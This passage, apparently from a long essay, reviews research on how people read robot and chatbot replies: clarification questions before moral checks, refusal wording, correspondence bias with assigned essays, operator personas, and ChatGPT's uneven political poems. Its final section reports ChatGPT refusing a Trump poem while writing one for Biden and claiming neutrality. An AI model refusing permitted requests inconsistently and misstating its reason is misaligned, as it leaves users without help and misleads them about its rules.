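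Refusing one option afterwards doesn't withdraw the implication. In the paper's example, a person tells a robot to punch "the student", and the robot asks whether he means Alice or Bob. When he says Alice, the robot replies that it can't punch her because that is forbidden. The question implied that the robot would punch at least one of them, so ruling out Alice leaves Bob. The refusal may even make the robot seem more willing to punch Bob. Suppose a listener first thought it equally likely that the robot would punch only Alice, only Bob, or either of them. The listener then gave Bob a two-in-three chance of being an acceptable target, and the refusal raises that to certainty.

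The listener could instead conclude that the robot never meant to punch anyone and had asked without thinking. A refusal that covers both students, such as "I don't hit people", would make this conclusion more likely. Jackson and Williams argue this but did not test it, because the videos in both experiments end with the robot's reply to the first command.

The robot asks its question without considering whether it would obey. The researchers used DIARC, the only robot architecture they knew of that could both reason about morality and ask for clarification. DIARC converts speech to text, works out what the speaker wants, and looks for the object he means. If two objects fit, it immediately asks which one. It checks whether the action is permissible only after settling on one object. A willing robot and an unwilling one would therefore both ask the question, so it is no better as evidence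 than a refusal forced by an operator's rule.

In his doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence*, Jackson (2022) distinguishes what a robot's user can observe from what its developer can. He uses the distinction to ask whether robots count as social agents, but it also applies here. A developer can see that the robot asks its question before the moral check, while a user sees only a robot that seems ready to do damage.

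### What 58 people concluded from two videos

For the 2019 experiment, the researchers recruited 60 Americans online and excluded two who failed an attention check. They first told participants that robots should behave ethically and not intentionally damage people's property. Everyone then watched a 15-second video in which a person asks Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall, whether Dan's experiment is still running. Pepper says it has been running all night and points to one of two computers. The exchange showed participants that the computers mattered.

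Participants then answered two questions, on seven-point scales, about whether the robot would believe it morally permissible to knock over one of the computers and whether they themselves believed it would be permissible for the robot to do so. Next, half of them saw the person ask the robot to knock over "the computer", and the other half saw the person ask it to inspect "the computer". In both videos, the robot asked whether to choose the one on the left or the right. Everyone then answered the same two questions again.

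Both ratings rose more among people who had seen the "knock over" video than among those who had seen the "inspect" video. The Bayes factor was 331 for what the robot would believe and 310 for what participants believed themselves.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, the null hypothesis (*H*₀) is that the video made no difference to how much ratings changed, and the alternative (*H*₁) is that it did. A factor of 331 means that the observed ratings (*D*) were 331 times more probable under the alternative. To find how probable each hypothesis now is, a reader multiplies the odds he gave beforehand by the factor:

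$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_0 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)}$$

A sceptic who had given the alternative a 1% chance should now give it 77%. The factor doesn't show how large the difference is or what caused it.

For each question, the two groups' average changes differed by about one standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' changes varied. Researchers usually call that a large effect, but with only 29 people in each group the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be from about half a standard deviation to 1.6. Average ratings also started low, at roughly 2 for participants' own view and 3 for the robot's on a scale where 7 meant completely permissible, so a rise may mean only that participants disapproved less.

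Williams, Jackson and Lockshin had reported the same pattern in 2018 in a preliminary study of written dialogues, with Bayes factors above 1,000 for both effects. In another written version, participants imagined giving the order themselves. They reacted to the problematic question much as people who watched the video did. The Bayes factor was 0.3, meaning that the data were about three times more probable if the two groups did not differ than if they did. Onlookers may be as susceptible as the person giving the order. But the video also introduced a real robot and a new speaker, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of watching.

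### What else could explain the change

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, rather than the robot's question, may have changed people's minds. The person in the video seems to work in the laboratory, so viewers might suppose he has a reason for asking a robot to knock over a computer. The comparison group heard a harmless request, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the request from the effect of the robot's question.

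The researchers also suggest that repeated exposure to the idea of knocking over a computer may have made it seem more acceptable. Both groups answered the same questions twice, so the questionnaire alone can't explain the difference between them, but only one group also heard the person and the robot discuss the idea.

A higher rating also needn't mean that participants cared less about damaging property. Jackson and Williams suggest people might have inferred that damaging important equipment was permissible, that the robot believed the computers weren't important, or that its creator had a good reason to make it capable of knocking them over. Only the first inference would weaken the norm against damaging property. Someone who decided the computers were junk could give a higher rating and still object to destroying laboratory equipment as strongly as before. The researchers proposed interviews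 to find out what people had inferred. They also didn't know whether the change would outlast the experiment or affect what people do.

This evidence is older and concerns robots. Participants had little experience with robots or AI, rating it at about 2 out of 7 on average. Jackson and Williams wrote that it was unknown whether the effects would arise with technologies such as Apple's Siri, which can talk but have no robot body. I have not checked whether anyone has since repeated the experiment with a language-model assistant.

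DIARC had to ask its question before any moral check, but a language model doesn't, so when an assistant asks what kind of padlock it is, that may be better evidence that it will help. But some providers run separate safety filters, like those that blocked a few of the replies Li and colleagues collected. If the model asks a question and a filter then blocks its answer, the user sees much the same sequence as the person who asked the robot to punch a student.

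### Checking every interpretation before asking

In their 2020 paper, Jackson and Williams moved the moral check ahead of the question. When a command is ambiguous, their algorithm does the following:

1. It lists every interpretation of the command, such as "get the plastic vase" and "get the fragile vase".
2. It copies the robot's model of the world and simulates each interpretation in the copy, so that nothing happens in the real world.
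3. It keeps the interpretations that the robot could carry out without a forbidden action or outcome. It sets aside the others and records why each one failed, including those that are physically impossible.
4. If at least two interpretations remain, the robot asks which of them the person means. If one remains, the robot says that it is assuming this one and begins. If none remains, it explains why it can't carry out any of them.

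The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated robot and a scene containing two notebooks, a plastic vase, a fragile vase and a mug. The robot may not destroy anything, and it may not fetch the fragile vase, perhaps because it might break the vase. When a person says "Get the vase", the robot simulates fetching each one. Fetching the fragile vase leads to a forbidden outcome, which leaves only one interpretation, so the robot says, "I am assuming you want me to get the plastic vase." It adds that it can't get the fragile one, then starts moving.

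If the person says "Get the notebook", both interpretations pass, and the robot asks whether he wants the red or the green one. If he says "Destroy the notebook", neither passes. The old system would have asked which notebook to destroy, but the new one says it can't destroy the green or the red one because destroying is forbidden. An assistant that followed this procedure would explain why it won't help with the neighbour's padlock, whether it opens with a key or a combination.

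The robot gives the speaker the benefit of the doubt by assuming that he meant the only permissible option. Even if he is acting in bad faith, he can't get the robot to do something forbidden, because it has already checked the action. It may still fetch the wrong object, for example if he meant a third vase that it couldn't see. The researchers considered having it ask for confirmation first but decided this would slow down people acting in good faith. They suggest adding that step where a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

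Very vague commands are harder to handle because a command like "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of interpretations, too many to simulate. The robot could ask the person to be more specific, which avoids naming anything forbidden. But by the Gricean argument, even that question implies that some interpretation would be acceptable. The algorithm also depends on the robot's list of forbidden actions and outcomes. If the list omits a harmful action, the robot will ask about it as if it were harmless.

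### Testing the remedy with a cash box

To test the new system, the researchers showed each of 80 people one of two videos. In both, an employee finds nobody else in the office, decides he deserves a bonus and asks Pepper to steal the cash box. With the old system, Pepper asks whether he means the green cash box or the red one. With the new system, it says it can't steal either one because stealing is forbidden.

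People who saw the refusal were less likely to think that the robot considered the theft permissible (Bayes factor 12,924) and less likely to consider it permissible themselves (Bayes factor 18.7). The evidence for the second difference is much weaker. A sceptic who had given it a 1% chance should now give it only 16%. People who saw the refusal also found the reply more appropriate and the robot more intelligent.

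This experiment helps address the alternative explanations for the 2019 results. The employee makes the same request in both videos, so the request can't explain why the two groups differed. Repetition can't easily explain the difference either. Pepper says "steal" four times when it refuses and twice when it asks, yet people who heard the refusal found stealing less acceptable.

But the researchers didn't ask for ratings before the video, so they can't tell whether the question made theft seem more acceptable or the refusal made it seem less so. They claim only that their system reinforced the norm or at least avoided weakening it. The experiment also tested only the case where no permissible interpretation remains, not the cases where the robot makes an assumption or asks about a shorter list.

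Pepper also cites a prohibition when it refuses, without saying who set it or why stealing is wrong. In the terms used for chatbot refusals, this is closer to a policy reason than an ethical one. People still attributed more disapproval to this robot than to the one that asked which box to steal. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have attributed even more disapproval to a robot that gave an ethical reason.

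### How strongly a robot should word its refusal

Once a robot has decided to refuse, it must choose how severely to criticise the request. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) treat when to refuse and how to phrase the refusal as separate problems. A stern refusal threatens the requester's positive face (their wish for approval), but a very polite one may suggest that the robot doesn't much mind the request.

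*Tact in Noncompliance* (Jackson, Wen and Williams, 2019) studied this with another 58 people. In its videos, Pepper teaches two students the board game Battleship. When one leaves to take a phone call, the other asks Pepper either for a hint about how to win or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper responds with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", or with a rebuke saying the request is wrong. Each participant saw all four combinations of request and reply and rated whether the reply was too harsh or not harsh enough.

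| Request | Mild question | Rebuke |
|---|---|---|
| A hint about the game | About right (weak evidence) | Too harsh (very strong evidence) |
| Looking in the wallet | Not harsh enough (weak evidence) | About right (weak evidence) |

The rebuke for asking for a hint was also the only reply that clearly made the robot less likeable. The researchers therefore advise designers to choose the milder reply when in doubt.

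The wording of the reply had no meaningful effect on how permissible participants thought it would be for the robot to comply. The researchers had expected the rebuke to lower these ratings. They suggest that it didn't because neither reply implied that the robot was willing to comply, whereas asking which computer to knock over does. If that is right, a robot can avoid weakening a norm without lecturing anyone. But the result also fits the view that people judge a request mainly by its content, whatever the robot says. The cash box experiment counts against the strongest version of that view, because people's judgements differed between two videos that contained the same request.

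The results on harshness held up in a larger study. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020), in *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, showed 118 people similar videos of Nao, a smaller robot whose shape the researchers considered less feminine than Pepper's. Participants again found the rebuke too harsh for the hint, and this time there was clear evidence that they found the mild question not harsh enough for the wallet.

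They also varied the robot's apparent gender by changing its name (Bob or Alice), its voice and the colour of its subtitles. Male participants tended to like the male robot more after a rebuke and the female robot less, though the individual comparisons were not statistically reliable. Participants overall found the robot too polite when it refused a man. The same words can therefore seem more or less severe depending on who appears to say them and to whom.

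An audience may matter too. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* (2022) points out that a robot that criticises someone in front of a team makes him look bad to the others. It proposes a simple mathematical model for balancing such social harm against the moral reasons for speaking up. *When Robots Say No* (2025) extends the choice of wording to refusals that voice concern or offer an alternative. For instance, a robot told to lift an overloaded crate may say it is worried about safety or offer to fetch a dolly.

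### When a robot gives moral advice

Robots can also express a moral view when someone asks for advice. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) had participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners. A repairman can let it crash, killing all four, or send it onto a side rail, where it will kill one other miner. He asks his assistant, either a human or a robot, what to do.

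Participants blamed robot advisers more than human ones, especially for advising the repairman not to switch the train. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the robot's blame for that advice at 5.3 and the human's at 3.4. For advising him to switch, the ratings were 4.2 and 3.3, an inconclusive difference. Participants trusted both robot and human advisers more when they advised saving the four miners.

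The researchers measured trust in the adviser's abilities separately from trust in its morals, meaning its ethics and sincerity. Overall, participants trusted the robot's abilities about as much as the human's, and slightly more when it recommended switching. But they rated its moral trustworthiness at 3.7 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for the human. People may therefore respect a robot's judgement about what will work but trust it less than a human for moral advice.

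Of the 370 people whose story had a robot adviser, 39% said that a robot can't meaningfully be blamed, and Starr and colleagues excluded their answers from these figures. In the computer experiment, participants had to rate what the robot "would believe" on a scale from completely impermissible to completely permissible. Some may have doubted that a robot has moral beliefs at all, but the scale gave them no way to say so.

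## Views stated to order: assigned essays, role-play and operators' instructions

AI assistants often state views because a user asks for a persuasive essay or a role-play, or because an operator has told them what to say. Researchers scripted everything the robot Pepper said about computers and cash boxes, yet viewers still drew conclusions about what it believed. People draw similar conclusions about human speakers, even when they know someone else chose the speaker's position.

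### Essays for and against Castro

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a 200-word essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by another student in a political science exam. Under the exam question above the essay, the writer had to defend Castro's Cuba, had to criticise it, or could choose. The readers then estimated his true attitude by predicting how far he would agree with ten statements, which gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

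In a second experiment, the essay was a draft speech for a college debate, and the team's adviser had either assigned the side or left it to the speaker. The average estimates were:

| | Pro-Castro, chosen | Anti-Castro, chosen | Pro-Castro, assigned | Anti-Castro, assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam essay | 59.6 | 17.4 | 44.1 | 22.9 |
| Debate speech | 57.7 | 22.9 | 41.3 | 23.7 |

When readers knew that someone had assigned the side, the gap between the pro and anti estimates shrank by only about half, from 42 points to 21 for the exam essay and from 35 to 18 for the debate speech. Readers of the debate speech had understood the situation, since they said that a speaker with an assigned side had very little choice. Some of them had just written a speech on an assigned side themselves, but this made no consistent difference.

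A third experiment used tape-recorded speeches on racial segregation. The speakers could draw on a list of stock arguments, so a fluent speech was weaker evidence that they had thought of the arguments themselves. Again, roughly half the gap remained.

Jones and Harris had set out to test a different idea, that listeners learn more from a free choice when the opinion is surprising. Few American students supported Castro, so an attack on him revealed little whether or not the writer had chosen it. In the debate experiment, as predicted, choice moved the estimate by 16 points for the pro-Castro speech and by less than one point for the anti-Castro speech. In the exam experiment, however, the difference was too small to be reliable.

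Readers also disagreed more than the averages suggest. Estimates for the assigned pro-Castro exam essay varied far more than those for any other essay, because some readers took it at face value and others almost ignored it. Unsure readers may have relied on their own opinions. Among seven people who read the assigned pro-Castro speech without first writing one, readers' own attitudes correlated at 0.93 with those they attributed to the speaker. Seven people are too few to establish this, but users who can't tell whether an assistant means what it says might also rely on their own opinions.

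Some speakers in the debate experiment gave a balanced speech instead of arguing their assigned side. Readers rated those assigned to attack Castro as more pro-Castro (about 40) than those assigned to defend him (33), so they took reluctance as a sign of disagreement. An assistant that hedges a one-sided essay could also seem to disagree with it, even if it hedges only because its developer trained it to mention the other side.

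### Why people take assigned words at face value

Psychologists call this tendency correspondence bias. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, define it as inferring a person's lasting dispositions from behaviour that the situation can entirely explain. By 1995, dozens of replications had ruled out the simplest explanations, such as unrealistic essays and misunderstood instructions. A better-known name, the fundamental attribution error, comes from Lee Ross, who argued in 1977 that people generally underestimate the power of situations.

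Gilbert and Malone think the bias has at least four causes. The simplest is that the observer doesn't know about the situation or can't see how it works. In a mock game show, researchers arbitrarily made some people quizmasters and let them write questions from their own obscure knowledge. The contestants couldn't answer many of them, and observers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter. A system prompt is even harder to allow for, because the user normally can't see it.

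An observer who knows that a writer was under pressure may still underestimate that pressure. In one study, nearly three-quarters of students predicted that they would refuse if an experimenter asked them to write an essay against their own views. In practice, almost everyone agrees to write it. Someone who thinks only a supporter would defend Castro will treat even an assigned defence as evidence of support. A user who has never asked an assistant to argue both sides of a question might make the same mistake.

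Knowing about the situation can also distort what people perceive. In another experiment, people watched a silent film of a woman in an interview. Those told beforehand that she was discussing sex saw more anxiety in her behaviour, and judged her a more anxious person, than those told she was discussing politics. Among people who learned the topic only after the film, those told it was sex judged her a less anxious person, because they allowed for the embarrassing subject. Similarly, a customer who knows that a shop has told its AI assistant to promote the shop's products may read a mild recommendation as a hard sell.

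Finally, people may form an impression first and then lack the attention to correct it. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull showed observers a nervous woman in conversation, with subtitles giving the topics, some embarrassing and some dull. Observers who had nothing else to do allowed for the topics when judging her, but those who had to memorise the topics did not, even though the task kept them in mind. A user absorbed in a role-play could likewise remember setting it up and still form an impression of the assistant's character from it.

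These experiments show that the bias can occur, but not how common it is. Gilbert and Malone point out that social psychologists deliberately choose situations whose power people underestimate. People sometimes overestimate a situation's power instead, as when a supervisor who watches an employee closely attributes too much of the employee's good behavior to being watched and too little to honesty.

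### When the inference is reasonable

A reader who infers something from an assigned essay need not be reasoning badly. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, uses Bayes' rule to work out what the reader should conclude. Let *A* be the writer's attitude, *E* the essay and *C* the circumstances in which he wrote it:

$$P(A \mid E, C) = P(A) \times \frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A, C)}{P(E \mid C)}$$

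If both fractions equal one, the essay and its circumstances are no evidence of the writer's attitude. The first equals one if the assignment had nothing to do with the writer's views, as when a coach assigns sides by coin toss, but not if the coach gives each debater the side he believes in. The second equals one if the writer would have been equally likely to produce this essay whatever he believed. This is hard to satisfy because a reluctant writer might refuse, hedge or argue feebly.

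People generally expect a writer under pressure to compromise between what he thinks and what someone has asked him to say. Jennings represents this as

$$\mu = a(1-s) + ps$$

where *a* is the writer's attitude, *p* is the position requested, *s* is the strength of the pressure from 0 to 1, and *μ* is the position the essay is most likely to take. Suppose attitudes run from −4 to 4 and a teacher asks for an essay at 2. With *s* at 0.5, a writer whose attitude is −2 will tend to produce a neutral essay, while one whose attitude is 2 will write what the teacher asked for. An essay at 2 is therefore evidence of agreement. If *s* is 1, both writers produce the same essay and the reader learns nothing.

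The model comes close to readers' average estimates for the Castro exam essays if it assumes they put the pressure at about 0.6. On this account, the readers could have reasoned soundly, and their mistake, if they made one, was to underestimate the pressure. Jones and Harris observed that the writers were still free to choose and arrange their arguments. They expected no effect if a speaker merely read out a speech someone had handed him.

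An essay that goes further than the assignment required is stronger evidence of the writer's attitude than one that only complies. With the pressure at 0.75 and a request for an essay at 2, the model's best estimate of that attitude is 0.72 if the essay is at 2, 2.16 if it is at 3, and −0.72 if it is at 1.

Jennings also had 246 people read essays for or against the death penalty and told them that the writers' sides had been assigned at random. They still attributed opposite attitudes to the two groups of writers, at 0.98 and −0.90. Readers who thought an essay went further than it had to attributed somewhat stronger views to its writer, as the model predicts, but the correlation was only 0.14.

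Readers can reason consistently and still reach a false conclusion if they start from wrong beliefs about how strongly an assignment affects what people write. They probably do start from such beliefs, because in earlier studies where the writers reported their real attitudes, readers' estimates of those attitudes were closer to the essays than to the reports.

### Three ways to give an assistant a position

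Suppose a user asks an assistant for a persuasive essay arguing that shops should stop selling lock-picking tools. If the assistant would argue just as forcefully for the opposite side, the pressure in Jennings's model is close to 1, and the essay is no evidence of what the assistant would say if asked for its opinion. The user can check by requesting the opposite essay. He would learn more from a refusal, or from something he didn't ask for, such as a closing note of disagreement or an attack on locksmiths.

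The essay is a performative assertion only to readers who know the user asked for it. If the user posts it online under the heading "What the AI thinks about lock-picking", other readers will take it as the assistant's sincere opinion.

A role-play request determines less of what the assistant writes. If a user asks it to play a burglar who boasts that every lock is fair game, he has chosen the character's outlook but not the words. The boast is part of the fiction, so he can't infer the assistant's own attitude to burglary from it. But if the character then explains how to open a particular padlock, the instructions may well be accurate, and the fiction gives him no reason to doubt them.

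Departures from an assigned role are also informative. In the grid-world experiment, the "chaotic evil" character reported abuse, so an observer who knew the role could tell that something else had influenced the choice.

When an operator tells an assistant what view to give, the user usually doesn't know the view was assigned. Suppose a hardware retailer tells its assistant to recommend the shop's own brand of padlock. A customer asks which lock is best, and the assistant replies, "I'd go for our own brand." The customer is much like someone who reads an assigned essay believing the writer chose which side to argue.

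A well-informed customer would allow for the possibility of such an instruction, as he would for a human salesman's commission. He should treat the recommendation mainly as the shop's position. If the assistant instead says that a competitor's cheaper lock would do, he should give that more weight, because the retailer is unlikely to have asked for it. If he later learns that the retailer wrote the recommendation word for word, he should drop any conclusion about how the model would compare padlocks, but he can still take the recommendation as the shop's position.

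### What the companies' rules assume

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for these cases. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, applies its honesty norms to sincere assertions. Arguing a side, writing persuasively and playing a role the user has set up don't count as lying. Neither does answering within a framework that is clear from context, such as explaining what a religious teaching means to believers.

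Anthropic uses "defaults" to mean what Claude does unless instructed otherwise. Operators can widen or narrow these defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the operators' limits, for example by asking for blunt criticism or crude language. Anthropic says these adjustments change the context, and therefore the best action, but not the underlying norms. So if Claude swears at a user's request, that doesn't mean it has given up a norm of courtesy.

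Operators can give Claude a different name and personality, confine it to certain subjects and have it keep their instructions confidential. Claude should generally follow an unusual restriction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, even if the operator doesn't state it. But an operator can't have Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Claude should also tell users what it can't help with, whatever the operator says, though it doesn't have to explain why.

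OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. In the 2025 editions, the company's own rules come first, then instructions from developers (its word for operators), then those from users. Below these are guidelines, which context can override without anyone saying so. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate permits some swearing. Honesty with the user is a default that a developer or user can override only explicitly, such as by asking the assistant to play a human, so a wish to spare someone's feelings isn't enough. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ in detail.

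The exception for performative speech works well when the user sets up the performance, but less well when the operator does, because the user may not know about it. A customer who chats with "Sam from the tool department" may not realise that Sam's name, cheerfulness and love of gardening all come from a system prompt, since only the operator and the model have that context. Anthropic's rule protects him if he thinks to ask whether Sam is human, but it doesn't help him work out which of Sam's opinions belong to the role.

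It is similarly hard for a customer to tell which defaults an operator has changed. The published rules cover only what operators in general may do, so he would have to guess at a particular operator's changes by comparing the rules with the assistant's behaviour. He can do that only if he knows which company's model he is using, and the operator may keep that confidential too. When Claude says that it can't discuss locks but doesn't say why, he knows to look for help elsewhere, but he can't tell whether the refusal comes from the shop's rules or from Claude's own objection.

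### A robot assigned to argue against medical marijuana

The closest test of whether people make allowances for a machine's instructions used a robot. Edwards and Edwards (2022), in *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, showed 231 Americans a one-minute speech by either a graduate assistant or Pepper. The speaker argued for or against legalising medical marijuana, which about nine in ten Americans support. The researchers said that the speaker had written the speech and had either chosen the position or received it as an assignment. Viewers then rated what the speaker "truly believes", from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it):

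| Speaker | For, chosen | For, assigned | Against, chosen | Against, assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.72 | 5.31 | 3.81 | 4.00 |
| Robot | 5.91 | 5.63 | 2.62 | 2.48 |

Even when the position was assigned, speeches for and against legalisation produced ratings 1.3 points apart for the human and 3.2 points apart for the robot. The robot's gap was almost the same as when it had supposedly chosen its position. Viewers were also more confident about the robot's beliefs than the human's, and no less confident when the speaker had no choice. But the researchers checked only whether viewers remembered the speaker's position, not whether they remembered who had chosen it. Some viewers may have missed or forgotten that it was assigned.

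Edwards and Edwards hesitate to call the viewers' judgement of the robot an error. A human debater can privately disagree with his speech, but a programmed robot presumably has no private opinion that its speech could misrepresent. Viewers may have reasoned that whatever the programmers made the robot say is its attitude, in the only sense it has one. If so, they fully considered the situation, even though their answers look as if they ignored it.

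This defence is weaker for a language model, which can argue for legalisation in one conversation and against it in the next. Even if it has no private opinion, it has tendencies that an assigned speech doesn't reveal, such as how it usually answers a neutral question. Someone who treats the latest assigned position as the assistant's own will often predict its next answer wrongly.

There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged the views of a chatbot told to take a side, so whether the findings about human writers apply to chatbots has not been tested. People who use chatbots to write essays every day may discount assigned positions more than viewers of Pepper did. Researchers could give everyone the same chatbot essay, telling one group that a user requested the position, telling another that an operator's hidden prompt required it, and giving a third no explanation. They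 should then ask separately what the chatbot would say unprompted and what its developer thinks.

### Machine, tool or companion

What people think an assistant is may also affect whether they take its statements as sincere. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 Americans without expertise in AI to four groups. Three groups watched videos of under five minutes. One group saw language models presented as machines, another as tools and a third as companions. The fourth group watched no video. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

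The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. Ratings rose by about half a point both for cognitive capacities, such as remembering and reasoning, and for those the researchers call emotional, which included having intentions and holding beliefs. Ratings of physical capacities, such as feeling tired, didn't change. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. The machine and tool videos didn't reliably lower the ratings.

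Even after the companion video, ratings for the emotional group averaged only 2.15. Viewers in the robot experiment readily said what Pepper truly believed, but they were answering a different question. Edwards and Edwards asked which belief the robot held and gave viewers no way to answer "none", whereas Chen and colleagues asked whether language models have such capacities at all. A person can therefore say that an assistant "believes" its recommendation without thinking that it has a mind.

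Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, summarise two ways philosophers have proposed to describe this attitude. Freiman and Miller call a chatbot's output "quasi-testimony", because testimony in the full sense seems to require beliefs and intentions that a chatbot may lack. Mallory suggests that users engage in a kind of pretence, treating the output as if it were testimony. But even a user who is pretending in this way must still separate "I'd go for our own brand" from the boasts of a fictional burglar, because the distinction between sincere and performative assertion still affects how they should use each statement.

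People can believe that a model has a richer mental life without trusting it more. Those who watched the companion video trusted language models' outputs less than those who watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77). In a follow-up nine months later with 604 people, the companion video again raised ratings of mental capacities, while people who watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Operators choose between such descriptions when they market an assistant as a friend or as software. Neither study tested whether this choice affects how people interpret a value statement or a refusal.

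### Control and responsibility

People seem to judge whether a speaker holds a view separately from whether it is responsible for stating it. Viewers of the robot that argued against medical marijuana thought it opposed legalisation whether or not it had chosen its position. But they rated it more favourably when it had not chosen, at 4.71 compared with 3.91 on a seven-point scale that combined qualities such as likability, competence and trustworthiness. Ratings of the human speaker showed no reliable difference. So if a newspaper published a retailer's system prompt, customers might think better of the assistant without changing their minds about what it believes.

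These ratings measured general impressions rather than blame. The runaway-train study measured blame, but its averages leave out the many people who said that a robot can't meaningfully be blamed, so they are weak evidence of how the public as a whole assigns responsibility to a machine.

Much of the evidence on chatbots comes from research on how they should explain their mistakes. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Song in which human-like agents restored trust better when they blamed themselves, while machine-like agents did better when they blamed something external. If the same holds for refusals, "my guidelines don't allow it" might suit an assistant that presents itself as software but sound evasive from one that presents itself as a friend.

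Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot. In one scene, a woman said that she liked solving problems and working in teams, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have told a boy the same. People preferred an apology that acknowledged her feelings to a stock "I'm sorry". Overall, they preferred apologies that explained the error, such as one that traced the suggestion to stereotypes in the chatbot's training data. That apology accepts responsibility ("my biased assumption") but also names a cause that the chatbot didn't control. The preferences don't show whether people thought the chatbot was sorry, or whether they blamed it, its developer or the data.

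## Uneven answers on political subjects

When an assistant refuses a political request, it often says it stays out of politics. A user can test that claim by asking for the same thing about a politician from another party. If the assistant refuses again, it may well have a general policy of abstaining. If it agrees, it has no such policy or doesn't follow it consistently.

The second reply also rules out some explanations for the first. If an assistant writes a poem praising one politician but won't write one praising another, the refusal can't be due to an inability to write poems or a general rule against praising public figures. Likewise, if the retailer's assistant says it never discusses opening locks and then explains how to open a bicycle lock, the customer knows that any rule it follows must be narrower than the one it stated. The two replies show that the assistant treated two subjects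 differently, but not why or whether anyone intended it.

### A poem for Biden but not for Trump

The best-known pair of answers dates from early 2023, when Joe Biden was the American president and Donald Trump his predecessor. A user asked ChatGPT for a poem about Trump's positive attributes and it refused, but it wrote one about Biden. According to a USA Today report, *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), ChatGPT said it was not programmed to produce content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature", yet it called Biden "a leader with a heart so true". The tweet reporting this drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*.

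A staff member at AllSides, a website that rates the political leaning of news outlets, tried the same pair on 31 January. *Biased AI?*, published by AllSides, reports that ChatGPT again claimed to be neutral but also said it would be inappropriate to glorify people with certain associations. The Biden poem contradicts the claim of neutrality but is consistent with the second reason, which is a judgement about the individual. A reader who believed that reason would conclude that ChatGPT disapproved of Trump.

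Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company was working to make the default settings "more neutral". OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* said that the company instructed the people who rate ChatGPT's replies not to favour any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". Semafor's sources said that OpenAI had never created a rule or training to make the model avoid Trump. Semafor suggested that raters had marked down incendiary replies of all kinds. Much of what people write about Trump online is incendiary, so the model may have learned to avoid his name as well as that tone.

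If that is right, critics who inferred that OpenAI had told ChatGPT to snub Trump were wrong, though they could correctly predict more refusals. The account comes from people at the company under criticism, and outsiders couldn't check it. The prediction also soon stopped holding. Brookings' *The politics of AI* reports the same uneven pair of responses in mid-April, but by early May ChatGPT would write the Trump poem. OpenAI has since replaced that model many times.

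Wording also mattered. The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Slams ChatGPT Over Joe Biden Poem* notes that some people got a Trump poem by phrasing the request differently. Changing only the name in the request still changes more than the party. Biden was in office and Trump was not, so a reluctance to praise former presidents would have produced the same two replies. Asking about Barack Obama and George W. Bush as well would have separated the effect of party from that of office.

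Pairs of opposite statements can also reveal that a model has no position where a single reply suggests one. Brookings gave ChatGPT such statements in separate conversations and told it to answer only "Support" or "Not support". On some subjects, such as abortion and gun control, it consistently took the left-leaning side. But it answered "Not support" to both the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy and the claim that it would be bad policy. Someone who tried only the first statement would have thought ChatGPT opposed a basic income.

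### One pair compared with ten

Chance can produce an uneven pair of answers because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, GPT-4.1 repeated Wikipedia's page "Anti-abortion movements" when researchers first asked it to, but refused 75 of 100 further requests. It refused to repeat "History of abortion" in all 100 attempts. A person who tried each page once therefore had a one-in-four chance of seeing GPT-4.1 repeat the page on anti-abortion movements and refuse the other. They might have taken that for a political preference, although the model usually refused both.

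Comparing two imaginary models shows how much repetition helps. The first refuses half of all requests for a flattering poem, regardless of the politician. The second refuses 90% of those requests for Trump and 10% for Biden.

| Result | Probability if the name makes no difference | Probability if the model favours Biden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request each: Trump refused, Biden granted | 0.25 | 0.81 | 3.2 |
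| Ten requests each: nine refusals for Trump, one for Biden | 0.0001 | 0.15 | about 1,570 |

A reader who had put the chance of favouritism at 10% should raise it to 26% after the single pair and to 99% after the ten. One pair is even weaker evidence if he sees it on social media, because the result he sees depends on who posts. If 1,000 people try the pair on the model that ignores names, about 250 will see it refuse only the Trump request and about 250 only the Biden request.

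In 2023, several people got the same uneven result over two and a half months, which chance alone doesn't explain well. But nobody counted the attempts that gave a different result, and some reports may not be independent. The Biden poem in Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* shares a couplet with the one Ingraham showed on television, so both may come from a single conversation.

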